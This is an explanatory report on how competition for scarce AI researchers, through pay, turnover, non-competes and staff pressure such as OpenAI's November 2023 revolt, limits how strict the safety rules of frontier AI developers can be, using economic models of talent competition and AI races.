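# How competition for AI researchers affects strict safety requirements

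## The market for AI researchers and the meaning of a strict requirement

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Training such a model takes computing power, data and people who know how to combine the two, and in 2025 and 2026 the companies competed for those people by offering pay comparable to that in professional sport. Some of the same companies have adopted safety rules for themselves, and governments have begun to write such rules into law. Following these rules takes time, staff and computing power. A researcher who dislikes this burden can often find another job within weeks, which may limit how demanding a rule can be.

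Most of the bidding is for capability researchers, the researchers and engineers who make AI models more capable. Safety specialists are people who can test advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or design and check safeguards. Some people do both jobs, but shortages of the two groups affect safety rules in different ways.

### How many people can lead frontier work

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI researchers companies are competing for. In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by the Gulf Times, eight sources gave figures ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) puts the number able to build frontier systems at scale at perhaps a few hundred. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the pool is much larger. He guessed that companies could find many thousands of suitable people, and that tens or even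 hundreds of thousands in the world could do the work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different groups. The low ones include only people who have already done the work at full scale, while Altman was counting people who could do it if someone found and hired them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a figure between the two from Zeki Data, a British data company, which used public information to identify 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. That total includes many machine-learning engineers and applied scientists whom a company could replace, and it probably misses some staff who leave little public trace. The low estimates come from insiders and recruiters who did not explain their methods.

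The size of the pool of qualified people matters a lot for a safety rule. A company that loses fifty engineers out of a pool of 20,000 has a hiring problem, but it may have to delay a frontier training project if it loses five of the few hundred people who have run one.

In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that individuals matter this much. They call the lone genius a legend of the software industry and cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011, in which larger teams consistently produced papers of greater impact. But the study covers published science, which differs from commercial model training, and a large team can still depend on two or three members who have done the job before. If Schneier and Sanders are right, though, a famous researcher's departure does less damage than the price of preventing it suggests.

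### Reported offers and confirmed pay

The highest figures are for offers, and the best known came from a competitor of the company making them. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers, while Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing payment and said the number combined different kinds of pay. 宁 (2026) reports all three accounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI salaries. Schneier and Sanders cite a reported Meta package of $250 million over four years for one start-up founder, and Ma mentions an offer that reportedly exceeded $1 billion.

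More ordinary pay packages are smaller, and the figures for them also come from unnamed sources. Reuters heard that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered a few researchers $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in extra shares to keep them from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. By comparison, top engineers at big technology companies receive an average of $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares, according to the same Gulf Times report.

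Confirmed pay figures exist mainly because Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reported that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, or about $322,000 for each of some 5,300 employees. Nearly two-thirds of the total was stock. The $322,000 overstates ordinary pay because it includes payroll taxes and benefits, but it leaves out restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive once they have met certain conditions, chiefly staying at the company. Anthropic had recorded no expense for these units by 30 June 2026 and had $23.7 billion still to record, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. At OpenAI, stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across about 4,000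 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial documents relayed by Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*.

None of this shows what a leading researcher earns. The closest confirmed figure for an individual is the pay of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who received $17.96 million in 2025, slightly less than the packages DeepMind reportedly offered its top researchers. His case also shows how uncertain a pay figure becomes when most of it is shares. The 1,717,000 stock units that Anthropic granted him that June counted as $9.26 million in his pay for the year but were worth around $30.3 million by the end of December, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

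Companies also pay for people through deals with their employers. In a "reverse acquihire", a large company takes a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up. Google's $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google three years earlier, and included non-exclusive rights to the start-up's technology (Quartz, 2026). Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence. These prices also cover technology or a shareholding, so they are a poor measure of what a company thinks a researcher is worth.

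### How often researchers move

In June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, Shazeer left his post as co-lead of its Gemini models for OpenAI. He is a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Within days of his departure, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one departure can set off others, which adds to the damage of losing a senior person.

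Lilian Weng stepped down in July from Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded with Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said the workload was making her ill. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining it to work on using AI models to build better ones. Thirteen of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had left by May, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, and Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported three of them returning to OpenAI in a single week in January. Weng's and Shazeer's moves are evidence of how easily senior people change employers, but not that safety rules drive anyone out, since Weng cited her health and Shazeer's public statement mentioned no dispute over rules.

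Broader data show many researchers changing employers, with large differences between companies. According to Zeki, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about twelve in mid-2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026, and 60 per cent of those who left it in the latest twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Other sources agree only loosely with these figures. 宁 cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a much lower ratio than Zeki's three to one, though the count covers a narrower job category and perhaps a different period. The same commentary gives Anthropic's researchers a median tenure of 0.8 years. Rapid hiring could explain this without constant turnover, since Anthropic grew from about 940 employees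 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so most of its staff could not have been there long.

Many employees also stay. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire of people hired between 2021 and early 2023. It found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These figures cover all staff and largely predate the bidding of summer 2025. Employment terms can also discourage people from leaving. Most of Anthropic's stock units require four years of service, and someone who leaves early generally gives up any unvested units. DeepMind has reportedly used noncompete clauses to keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while paying their full salary (Fortune, 2025).

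### Why the supply grows slowly

High pay normally draws people into an occupation, and to some extent it has done so here. Hiring for research and engineering roles at the companies Zeki follows has grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022, and mathematicians and theoretical physicists have moved into AI. Even so, US government economists judged in the White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) that demand for AI talent appeared to be outgrowing the supply from American universities, though they cautioned that demand was very hard to measure.

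The scarcest skill is leading pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Universities cannot teach it, so more graduates would not remove the shortage. Building a frontier model requires many choices about its size, the mixture of data and the order of training steps, and people learn which choices work by making them and watching runs fail. Researchers in China call this accumulated knowledge a "recipe". Only a handful of companies own the clusters of ten thousand or more chips needed to acquire it, and even inside those companies few people ever direct a full run. One experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so managers have good reason to give it to somebody who has done it before. That account comes from 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, in which a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in all of China could lead a large pre-training project.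 The number of companies where people can learn the skill may even be falling there. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training.

Researchers who move between companies spread their know-how, which should enlarge the pool of qualified people over time. That takes years, however, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a worry among some researchers that AI systems will take over enough of the work to end their bargaining power before then.

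### Strict, binding and voluntary requirements

Most safety rules would give a capability researcher no reason to leave. If a rule required a developer to publish a summary of test results, for example, other staff could do the work in a few weeks. This report is about strict requirements, which are safety rules that can delay or stop the training or release of a model, or that take a substantial share of a developer's staff and computing power. An example would be a rule that no model can go on sale until testers have established that it cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tests went badly, the release would be delayed, and the people who had spent a year on the model would have to wait.

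A requirement's strictness is separate from who enforces it. A requirement is binding if the law enforces it and the company cannot drop it on its own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The act is binding but not very strict, because it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

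A voluntary commitment is a safety rule that a company sets for itself and can change, such as Anthropic's willingness to have evaluators embedded in the company. Voluntary rules can also be strict. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. A company that makes such calls honestly will sometimes have to hold a model back. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures.

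### Outside options and coverage

How a strict rule affects a researcher depends on their outside option, which is the best other job open to them, counting pay, shares and the work itself. The work can matter more than the money. Noam Brown, who helped to build OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI had not made him the best financial offer in 2023, but he chose it because it would put people and computing power behind the research he wanted to do. A rule that takes computing power away from such a person makes the job worse even if the salary stays the same. Tighter publication rules may have had a similar effect at DeepMind, where Zeki's researchers think they weakened the company's appeal to scientists. But DeepMind was also turning towards commercial products at the time, and its rivals could offer shares ahead of a stock market listing, so nobody can say how much the publication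 rules contributed.

Coverage is the share of competing employers to which a requirement applies. If only one of the ten companies in Zeki's data adopts a strict rule, its researchers can move to the other nine. If a law binds all ten, researchers can't escape the rule by moving among them, although start-ups and foreign companies may still be options. The most senior researchers can found their own start-ups, as Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did with three well-known colleagues in August 2026. Anthropic seems to consider coverage in its own plans. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does the same.

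Applying a strict rule to more companies does not relieve a shortage of safety specialists and may worsen it. A company that adopts a strict rule when capability researchers are scarce risks losing some of them, but a shortage of safety specialists makes the rule itself hard to carry out, because too few people can run the tests. A law that requires ten companies to test at once needs more testers than one company's policy does. Data on the number of safety specialists are poor. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, one technology executive lists AI safety researchers among the most aggressively recruited positions, and a staffing executive calls their expertise globally scarce, but neither gives a headcount.

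One central question is therefore what safety requirements a company can set for itself when its researchers can leave for a less strict competitor. The other is what a government can require of companies, given that it can bind many employers at once but cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do the work.

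## Why a safety rule adopted by one company can cost it researchers

Most of a leading researcher's pay comes as company shares, so a safety rule that delays a product can reduce that pay. If another company offers a similar job without the rule, the researcher can leave instead of accepting the loss. Whether they leave depends on how much they would lose by staying, what other companies offer and what it costs to move.

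### A researcher's choice in numbers

A simple model combines these considerations. Let *w* be the researcher's cash pay, *s* the value they expect their shares to have, and *v* the value in dollars that they place on their employer's conduct, including its caution. Let *O* be their outside option and *m* the cost of moving. The researcher stays if

*w + s + v > O − m*

Unvested shares are part of *s*, because a researcher who resigns loses them. The cost of moving covers other losses, such as months out of work, the risk of a lawsuit and the effort of settling into a new team. The value *v* can be negative, for instance if the researcher thinks a safety rule is pointless.

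In a hypothetical case, a researcher earns $1.0 million in cash and expects shares worth $4.0 million. A rival offers $1.0 million in cash and shares worth $4.3 million, but moving would cost the researcher $0.5 million. If *v* is zero for simplicity, staying is worth $5.0 million and leaving is worth $4.8 million, so the researcher stays. Then the company pauses training for safety reasons, and its shares lose a quarter of their value. Staying is now worth $4.0 million, so the researcher leaves.

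| Situation | Staying ($ million) | Leaving ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5.0 | 4.8 | Stays |
| Only the researcher's company pauses | 4.0 | 4.8 | Leaves |
| A rule makes both companies pause | 4.0 | about 3.7 | Stays |
| Both pause, but a third company outside the rule makes the rival's original offer | 4.0 | 4.8 | Leaves |

The company could keep this researcher by paying $0.8 million more. Economists call this a compensating differential, the extra pay a worker needs to accept a feature of the job they dislike. A researcher who valued the pause itself at $0.8 million would need no extra money. But the company may not know who feels that way, or who has a rival offer, so it might have to raise everyone's pay, which would cost $160 million for 200 researchers.

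A rule that binds both companies removes the problem because it also lowers the value of the rival's offer. The rival's shares fall from $4.3 million to about $3.2 million, so a researcher no longer gains financially by moving. But the rule has to cover every company that could make a good offer, since a single well-funded rival outside it is enough to bring the problem back.

Whether a researcher leaves also depends on how far the company's shares fall. This researcher was only $0.2 million better off staying, so they would have left if the shares had fallen by more than 5 per cent, but not if a testing requirement had lowered them by 1 per cent. Colleagues with worse offers might stay through a long pause, so a company with a strict rule first loses the people its competitors want most.

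The example leaves out some effects that could change the result. Customers might switch to the rival during the pause and raise the value of its shares, which would make leaving more attractive. A capability researcher might also dislike having no large model to train. But a pause that prevented a serious accident could make the company's shares worth more in the long run, and a researcher who expected this would have less reason to leave.

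### How one company's weak rules raise pay at another

Economists have studied a similar problem among company managers. Shareholders use a set of checks, called corporate governance, to stop managers from running a company for their own benefit. In *Corporate Governance Externalities*, Acharya and Volpin (2010) asked why companies that are free to adopt strong checks may choose weak ones.

In the model, two companies compete for two talented managers. Each company has room for both, so managers are scarce. A manager can work for the shareholders or engage in misconduct for a private benefit worth *B*. To prevent misconduct, a company can pay so well for success that misconduct is not worthwhile, or spend money on auditing and monitoring. The level of governance, *g*, is the probability that shareholders can detect misconduct and fire the manager. It costs the company *Kg²/2*, where *K* measures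 how expensive monitoring is. Stronger governance costs more but allows the company to pay its manager less.

Competition reduces this saving. A manager who turns down an offer has a probability *π* of hearing from the other company, and a probability *μ* of getting to name their own terms. The first company's governance has no effect on what the manager can get in either case, so better governance lowers pay only in the remaining cases. If both companies have the same costs, each chooses

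*g = (1 − π − μ)B/K*

although the efficient level is *B/K*. Suppose, as an illustration, that *B/K* is 0.8, *μ* is 0.1 and *π* is 0.3. Each company then chooses a governance level of 0.48. Without competition for managers it would choose 0.72.

The two companies affect each other because a manager could work for either one. A company with weak governance has to pay its managers more, and its competitor has to match that pay. This applies fairly directly to AI, because a developer without a strict safety rule may be able to offer researchers more valuable shares, and a cautious developer then has to match that offer.

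Other parts of the model fit AI less well. Good governance lets a company pay its managers less, so even a selfish company wants some of it, whereas a safety rule does not make researchers cheaper. In the model, weak governance hurts shareholders. Acharya and Volpin note that a government concerned only with total wealth would require as little governance as possible, because high pay only transfers money while monitoring uses up resources. An AI safety rule protects people outside the company, and the model does not include this reason for a government to impose one.

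In the model, common rules are also justified only under certain conditions. If the companies have the same governance costs, a minimum standard of *B/K* brings both to the efficient level. If their costs differ widely, a higher standard benefits the company with lower costs and harms the other, which had already chosen the best level for itself. Similarly, an AI safety rule could benefit some companies and harm those with higher costs, which would then have reason to oppose it even if it stopped their researchers from leaving.

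Acharya and Volpin found that an established company might keep its governance weak on purpose. This drives up managers' pay, so a new company that has to satisfy outside investors may be unable to afford managers. By the same reasoning, a rich AI developer with loose rules could make researchers too expensive for a cautious start-up.

Some evidence for the theory comes from ordinary companies. *Competition for Managers and Corporate Governance*, by Acharya, Volpin and Gabarro, found that in a sample of US firms, better chief executives tended to work where governance was weak. That fits the theory, but powerful executives may also have weakened the governance themselves.

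### Rewarding the work that companies can measure

Competition for staff may also weaken safety without anyone leaving, by changing what companies reward. Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told the US commission investigating the financial crisis that a bank felt it had to copy its competitors' pay practices because otherwise "the people are going to leave my place and go someplace else". *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) opens with this quote and presents a theory of how this happens.

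In one economic model, employees divide their effort between a task that the company can measure, such as sales, and one that it cannot, such as avoiding excessive risk. The company pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured output. Employees do the unmeasured task only because they think it is right or care about their reputation, and a higher bonus draws effort away from it. The most efficient bonus is therefore moderate.

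Bénabou and Tirole assume that companies cannot see how talented each applicant is. If they could, competition would raise only the fixed salary. Because they cannot, a company that offered a high fixed salary would attract less talented applicants as well. A high bonus avoids this, because people who produce more earn more from it. Companies competing for talent therefore raise bonuses above the efficient level, and their most productive employees neglect the unmeasured task. Each company would like to rely more on long-term rewards, but a company that did so alone would lose talented employees to the others.

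The theory covers finance, medicine, science and business in general. It could apply to AI because a company can measure a model's test scores more easily than the care someone took to look for hidden faults. It probably describes less prominent staff better than famous researchers, because outsiders have a harder time seeing what less prominent staff contributed. Employers can judge a famous researcher's talent from past work, and famous researchers are paid mostly in shares of the whole company, which leaves less room for a personal bonus.

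Bénabou and Tirole also show that if employees are equally skilled and differ only in how much they care about doing the right thing, competition for them either improves matters or makes no difference. How far this offsets the harm in AI depends on how many researchers care about an employer's safety record.

### Leaving before the risks appear

A person who changes jobs often may never have to answer for a bad decision. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2012), written after the financial crisis, models this problem. In finance, "alpha" means the ability to earn high returns without taking high risks.

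Managers in the model choose between safe and risky projects. A risky project earns more at first but later makes a loss if the manager is bad. At the start, nobody knows which managers are good, not even the managers themselves, and the company can find out only if a manager stays with a risky project for two periods. If managers cannot leave, the company learns who is good, gives the bad ones safe projects and pays everyone the same. If they can leave, competitors offer the good managers more, and the company can no longer afford to pay the bad ones as much. Managers who fear they may be bad therefore move before anyone can tell, and start another risky project at the next company.

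A company can try to prevent this by withholding all pay until the end of a manager's career, but that works only if careers are short. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe project earns 7, that a risky one earns 10 but loses 5 later under a bad manager, and that half of all managers are good. With a career of 13 periods, a manager who turns out to be good after two periods can earn 100 by staying, and would earn the same by leaving, even after losing the pay for those two periods. If the career is any longer, leaving pays more and the company cannot keep its best managers.

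The model suits traders better than AI researchers. Large teams build AI systems, so a company may struggle to trace a fault to one person even if everybody stays. In the model, moving also stops being useful to managers once they know how good they are, and experienced researchers probably know this already. Where the problem does exist, testing an AI system before release would help because it can reveal faults while the people responsible are still at the company.

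### Competition between AI developers

These models of employment don't include a race to build a dangerous technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

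As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of a catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Whether more companies mean more risk depends on how a model represents the race. In the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

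In the 2026 model, if a company can convince its competitors that it will go more slowly, they should slow down too, according to an article on the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Gan (2026) presents a less optimistic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that model, competitors slow only part of the way when one company holds back, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule.

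Gan also estimates how much a common rule could slow development between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, that stage takes 18 months with three companies racing and 69 months under a common rule. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other numbers to fit it.

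Neither the Chicago model nor Gan's has researchers who change employers. In the Chicago model, a company can shift resources from speed to safety without losing any of them. If its researchers could leave, the company might lose some to a competitor, which could then go faster. This would make it less likely that one company's caution slows down the rest. A company's promise to go slowly would also be less convincing if everyone knew the company might have to break it to keep its staff.

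Rules shared by several companies avoid this problem only for the things they cover. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties for breaking it. A researcher who disliked the audits could not escape them by moving to another signatory that complied. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, so a company that paused would still be acting alone. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

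### What a departing researcher takes along

A company that hires a departing researcher gains both their labor and some of the knowledge needed to train frontier models. Much of this knowledge is tacit, or hard to write down, so it spreads mainly when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites research on "learning by hiring", in which companies acquired technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable employers. Other studies it cites found that limits on job changes affected how much outside knowledge companies could absorb.

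AI know-how probably spreads in the same way, though some of it may be less useful at a new employer. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that people usually acquire AI skills by working at advanced companies, so their later moves could be a powerful way of spreading knowledge. But it adds that AI expertise may depend more on the setting where it was learned than older computing skills did. For example, a researcher who knows how to train a model on one company's chips and software may need time to adapt to another's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes a stronger view, describing high staff turnover as a cause of rapid knowledge transfer between organisations and countries.

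This matters for safety because a company with a large lead has time to be careful. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for three months to fix a safety problem, it should still be three months ahead when it resumes. But if two members of its training team join the competitor during the pause and save it two months of failed experiments, the lead shrinks to one month. A company that expected this might shorten the pause or skip it.

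A cautious company can also gain from staff moving between companies if it hires more people than it loses, as Anthropic did in 2025. Researchers who leave can take safety methods with them, which may make a less careful employer safer.

If all know-how spread immediately, companies would have less reason to race. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company immediately publishes its findings about AI capabilities. No company can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Hiring instead spreads knowledge to one competitor at a time, often months late, so it can shorten a careful company's lead while leaving everyone with a reason to race.

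### Non-competes, notice periods and trade-secret suits

Companies can discourage departures by raising the cost of moving. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a certain time. During garden leave, a paid notice period, the employee stays away from work and cannot start another job. In the earlier example, the researcher left a company that paused alone because moving cost only $0.5 million. If a year away from the field raised that cost to $1.5 million, the researcher would stay, because leaving would be worth $3.8 million and staying $4.0 million. Even if they left, some of their knowledge would be out of date by the time a competitor could use it.

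Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes non-compete agreements void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 the state has extended the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. They can reward people for staying, for example with shares that vest over four years, but they generally cannot stop a California employee from resigning and joining a competitor the next day. Agreements not to hire each other's staff would generally violate US antitrust law.

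A company can still sue over trade secrets. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from prospective hires. Such a suit may make a competitor more careful about whom it hires and what it asks them. It offers less protection for tacit knowledge, because the law protects particular secrets, such as a file of training settings, but leaves researchers free to use their general skill and experience, including a better sense of which experiment to try next.

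Employers in Britain have more power to delay a move. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly applied its non-competes especially to staff on important projects such as the Gemini models. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, and added, "That's forever in AI." It also reports that Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, made the dispute public.

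DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen despite the clauses. It might have fallen further without them, and they may have delayed the spread of know-how. But a strict clause makes a job less attractive to candidates, and a company may have to pay them more to sign.

A government could discourage job changes more directly. Acharya and colleagues considered a tax on managers who change employers, set so high that nobody would move. In their model, this ends the excessive risk-taking, but they thought it might be hard to apply in practice. They also acknowledged drawbacks that the model leaves out. People who cannot move have less reason to improve their skills, they may get stuck in jobs that suit them badly, and their employers gain power over them.

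Limits on movement also make it harder for people to leave an employer they think is not careful enough. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) notes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they were concerned that OpenAI was expanding its technology without sufficient safeguards. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A year-long non-compete would have made such moves much harder and delayed the founding of Anthropic, which presents itself as more cautious.

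The stay-or-leave model gives the same result. Suppose the company abandons a safety commitment that the researcher values at $0.6 million. Staying is then worth $4.4 million. If moving costs $0.5 million, the rival's offer is worth $4.8 million after that cost, and the researcher leaves. If moving costs $1.5 million, the offer is worth only $3.8 million, so the researcher stays even though the company broke its commitment. A contract could release staff from a non-compete if the company dropped a published safety commitment, but someone outside the company would have to decide whether it had done so.

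## Staff pressure and company safety commitments since 2023

### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it would hire him to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join him at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned five days after his dismissal because of pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

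The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, anyone who stayed would have held shares that had lost most of their value, so even an employee who agreed with the board had a reason to sign. The letter also didn't commit anyone to resign. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many people felt strongly about Altman, and nobody knows how many would have moved to Microsoft.

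In one sense OpenAI's staff vetoed oversight, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but the employees made the decision impossible to sustain. However, the employees had an unusually good alternative. Microsoft offered to hire all of them, so they could have kept their colleagues, and it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology. A whole workforce can rarely change employers together, even though a single researcher who dislikes a safety rule can often find another job.

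The revolt is weaker evidence about safety rules, because the board never said that Altman had broken one. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even if she is right, the employees were not rejecting a safety rule, since the board had given them almost no explanation for the dismissal.

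Some of those who sided with Altman also cared a great deal about safety. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman and later said he regretted his part in it. Sutskever also signed the employees' letter, and the next year he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The board would probably have met less resistance if it had stopped a training run and shown staff evidence of a danger, rather than removing a popular chief executive without saying why.

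### The argument that staff make pauses costly

The revolt showed employees at other companies what they could achieve by threatening to leave. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this to a conditional pause, in which a company stops developing more capable models because its models have reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards.

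According to this argument, a sudden pause would take away the main work of the people training the most advanced models. Managers would have to move senior people into other roles, and some employees might have little to do or lose their jobs. These employees are also the best able to resist, because they often have higher status than safety or product staff and have usually been at the company longer than product staff. They can rally their colleagues against the decision, or resign and take special skills and inside knowledge to a competitor that is still training models.

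Companies that pause development lose researchers to those that don't, so a company that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause. Each competitor that hires experienced researchers also gets closer to the dangerous level of capability, and any of them might fail to stop there. A pause that scattered one company's researchers could therefore leave more companies building dangerous models than before.

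This reasoning has little evidence behind it. The post's author admits at the start to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies were run, and assumes that the companies had basically no plans for a pause. A commenter who appeared to work at Anthropic replied that the company had thought about what it would do. The commenter expected a pause to be stressful, but attributed the stress to whatever would have made the pause necessary.

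### Ways to keep staff through a pause

The post recommends giving employees plenty of notice of a pause. A company could run an internal market in which employees bet on the chance of one, and warn everyone if it looked likely within a year. It could also keep an up-to-date plan for who would work where. One commenter suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team they would join when training stopped.

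Commenters disagreed about how practical this was. One thought large companies rarely redirect much of their workforce within weeks unless something like the COVID-19 pandemic forces them to. Another said that software companies reorganise all the time, and that people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. Relatively few researchers would need new projects, and the good ones would probably already have ideas for safety work. But some of the most valuable researchers chose their employer for the chance to run large experiments, as Noam Brown did when he joined OpenAI, and a smaller safety project may not satisfy them.

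Another proposal is to give unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of $322,000 a quarter, a year's leave for 200 people would cost about $258 million, and leading researchers would cost far more than average. Leave also works only if employees accept it. Ambitious researchers may not want to spend two years away from a field that changes so quickly, and in California, those who would rather train models can resign and join a competitor.

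A commenter proposed that companies pay employees mainly in money that keeps its value when capability work stops, instead of a share in future profits. Another participant agreed and suggested that companies buy back the shares their staff already hold. This would help someone like the researcher in the stay-or-leave model, who left because a pause had lowered the value of their shares, but it would be expensive for a company that pays mostly in stock, as Anthropic does. Paying ordinary salaries would also remove the incentive to stay that unvested shares provide. A cash bonus for employees who remain until the end of a pause could replace that incentive.

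The post also suggests building a culture that honours small personal sacrifices for safety, and having companies agree to pause together. A joint pause addresses the problem most directly, because it leaves researchers with fewer places to go. A company might avoid an abrupt change by expanding its safety work early. One commenter argued that if safety already took up several tenths of a company's staff and resources, the rest of the workforce could move into safety work gradually.

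One commenter doubted that these measures would be enough. They argued that a company that paused would give up its lead and spend money keeping people away from capability work. New researchers would meanwhile learn the scarce skills, so paying the existing experts to wait would not hold back progress for long. This commenter thought a pause was probably impossible unless several major governments restricted access to AI by law. Another commenter expected governments to nationalise AI companies and ban researchers from working for anyone else. Researchers could then no longer leave for another employer, but this commenter thought governments would race ahead for military reasons.

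### OpenAI's competitor clause

Companies have since loosened some of their commitments, and their published reasons can be used to partly check this argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary commitment, lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it then requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that looser safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

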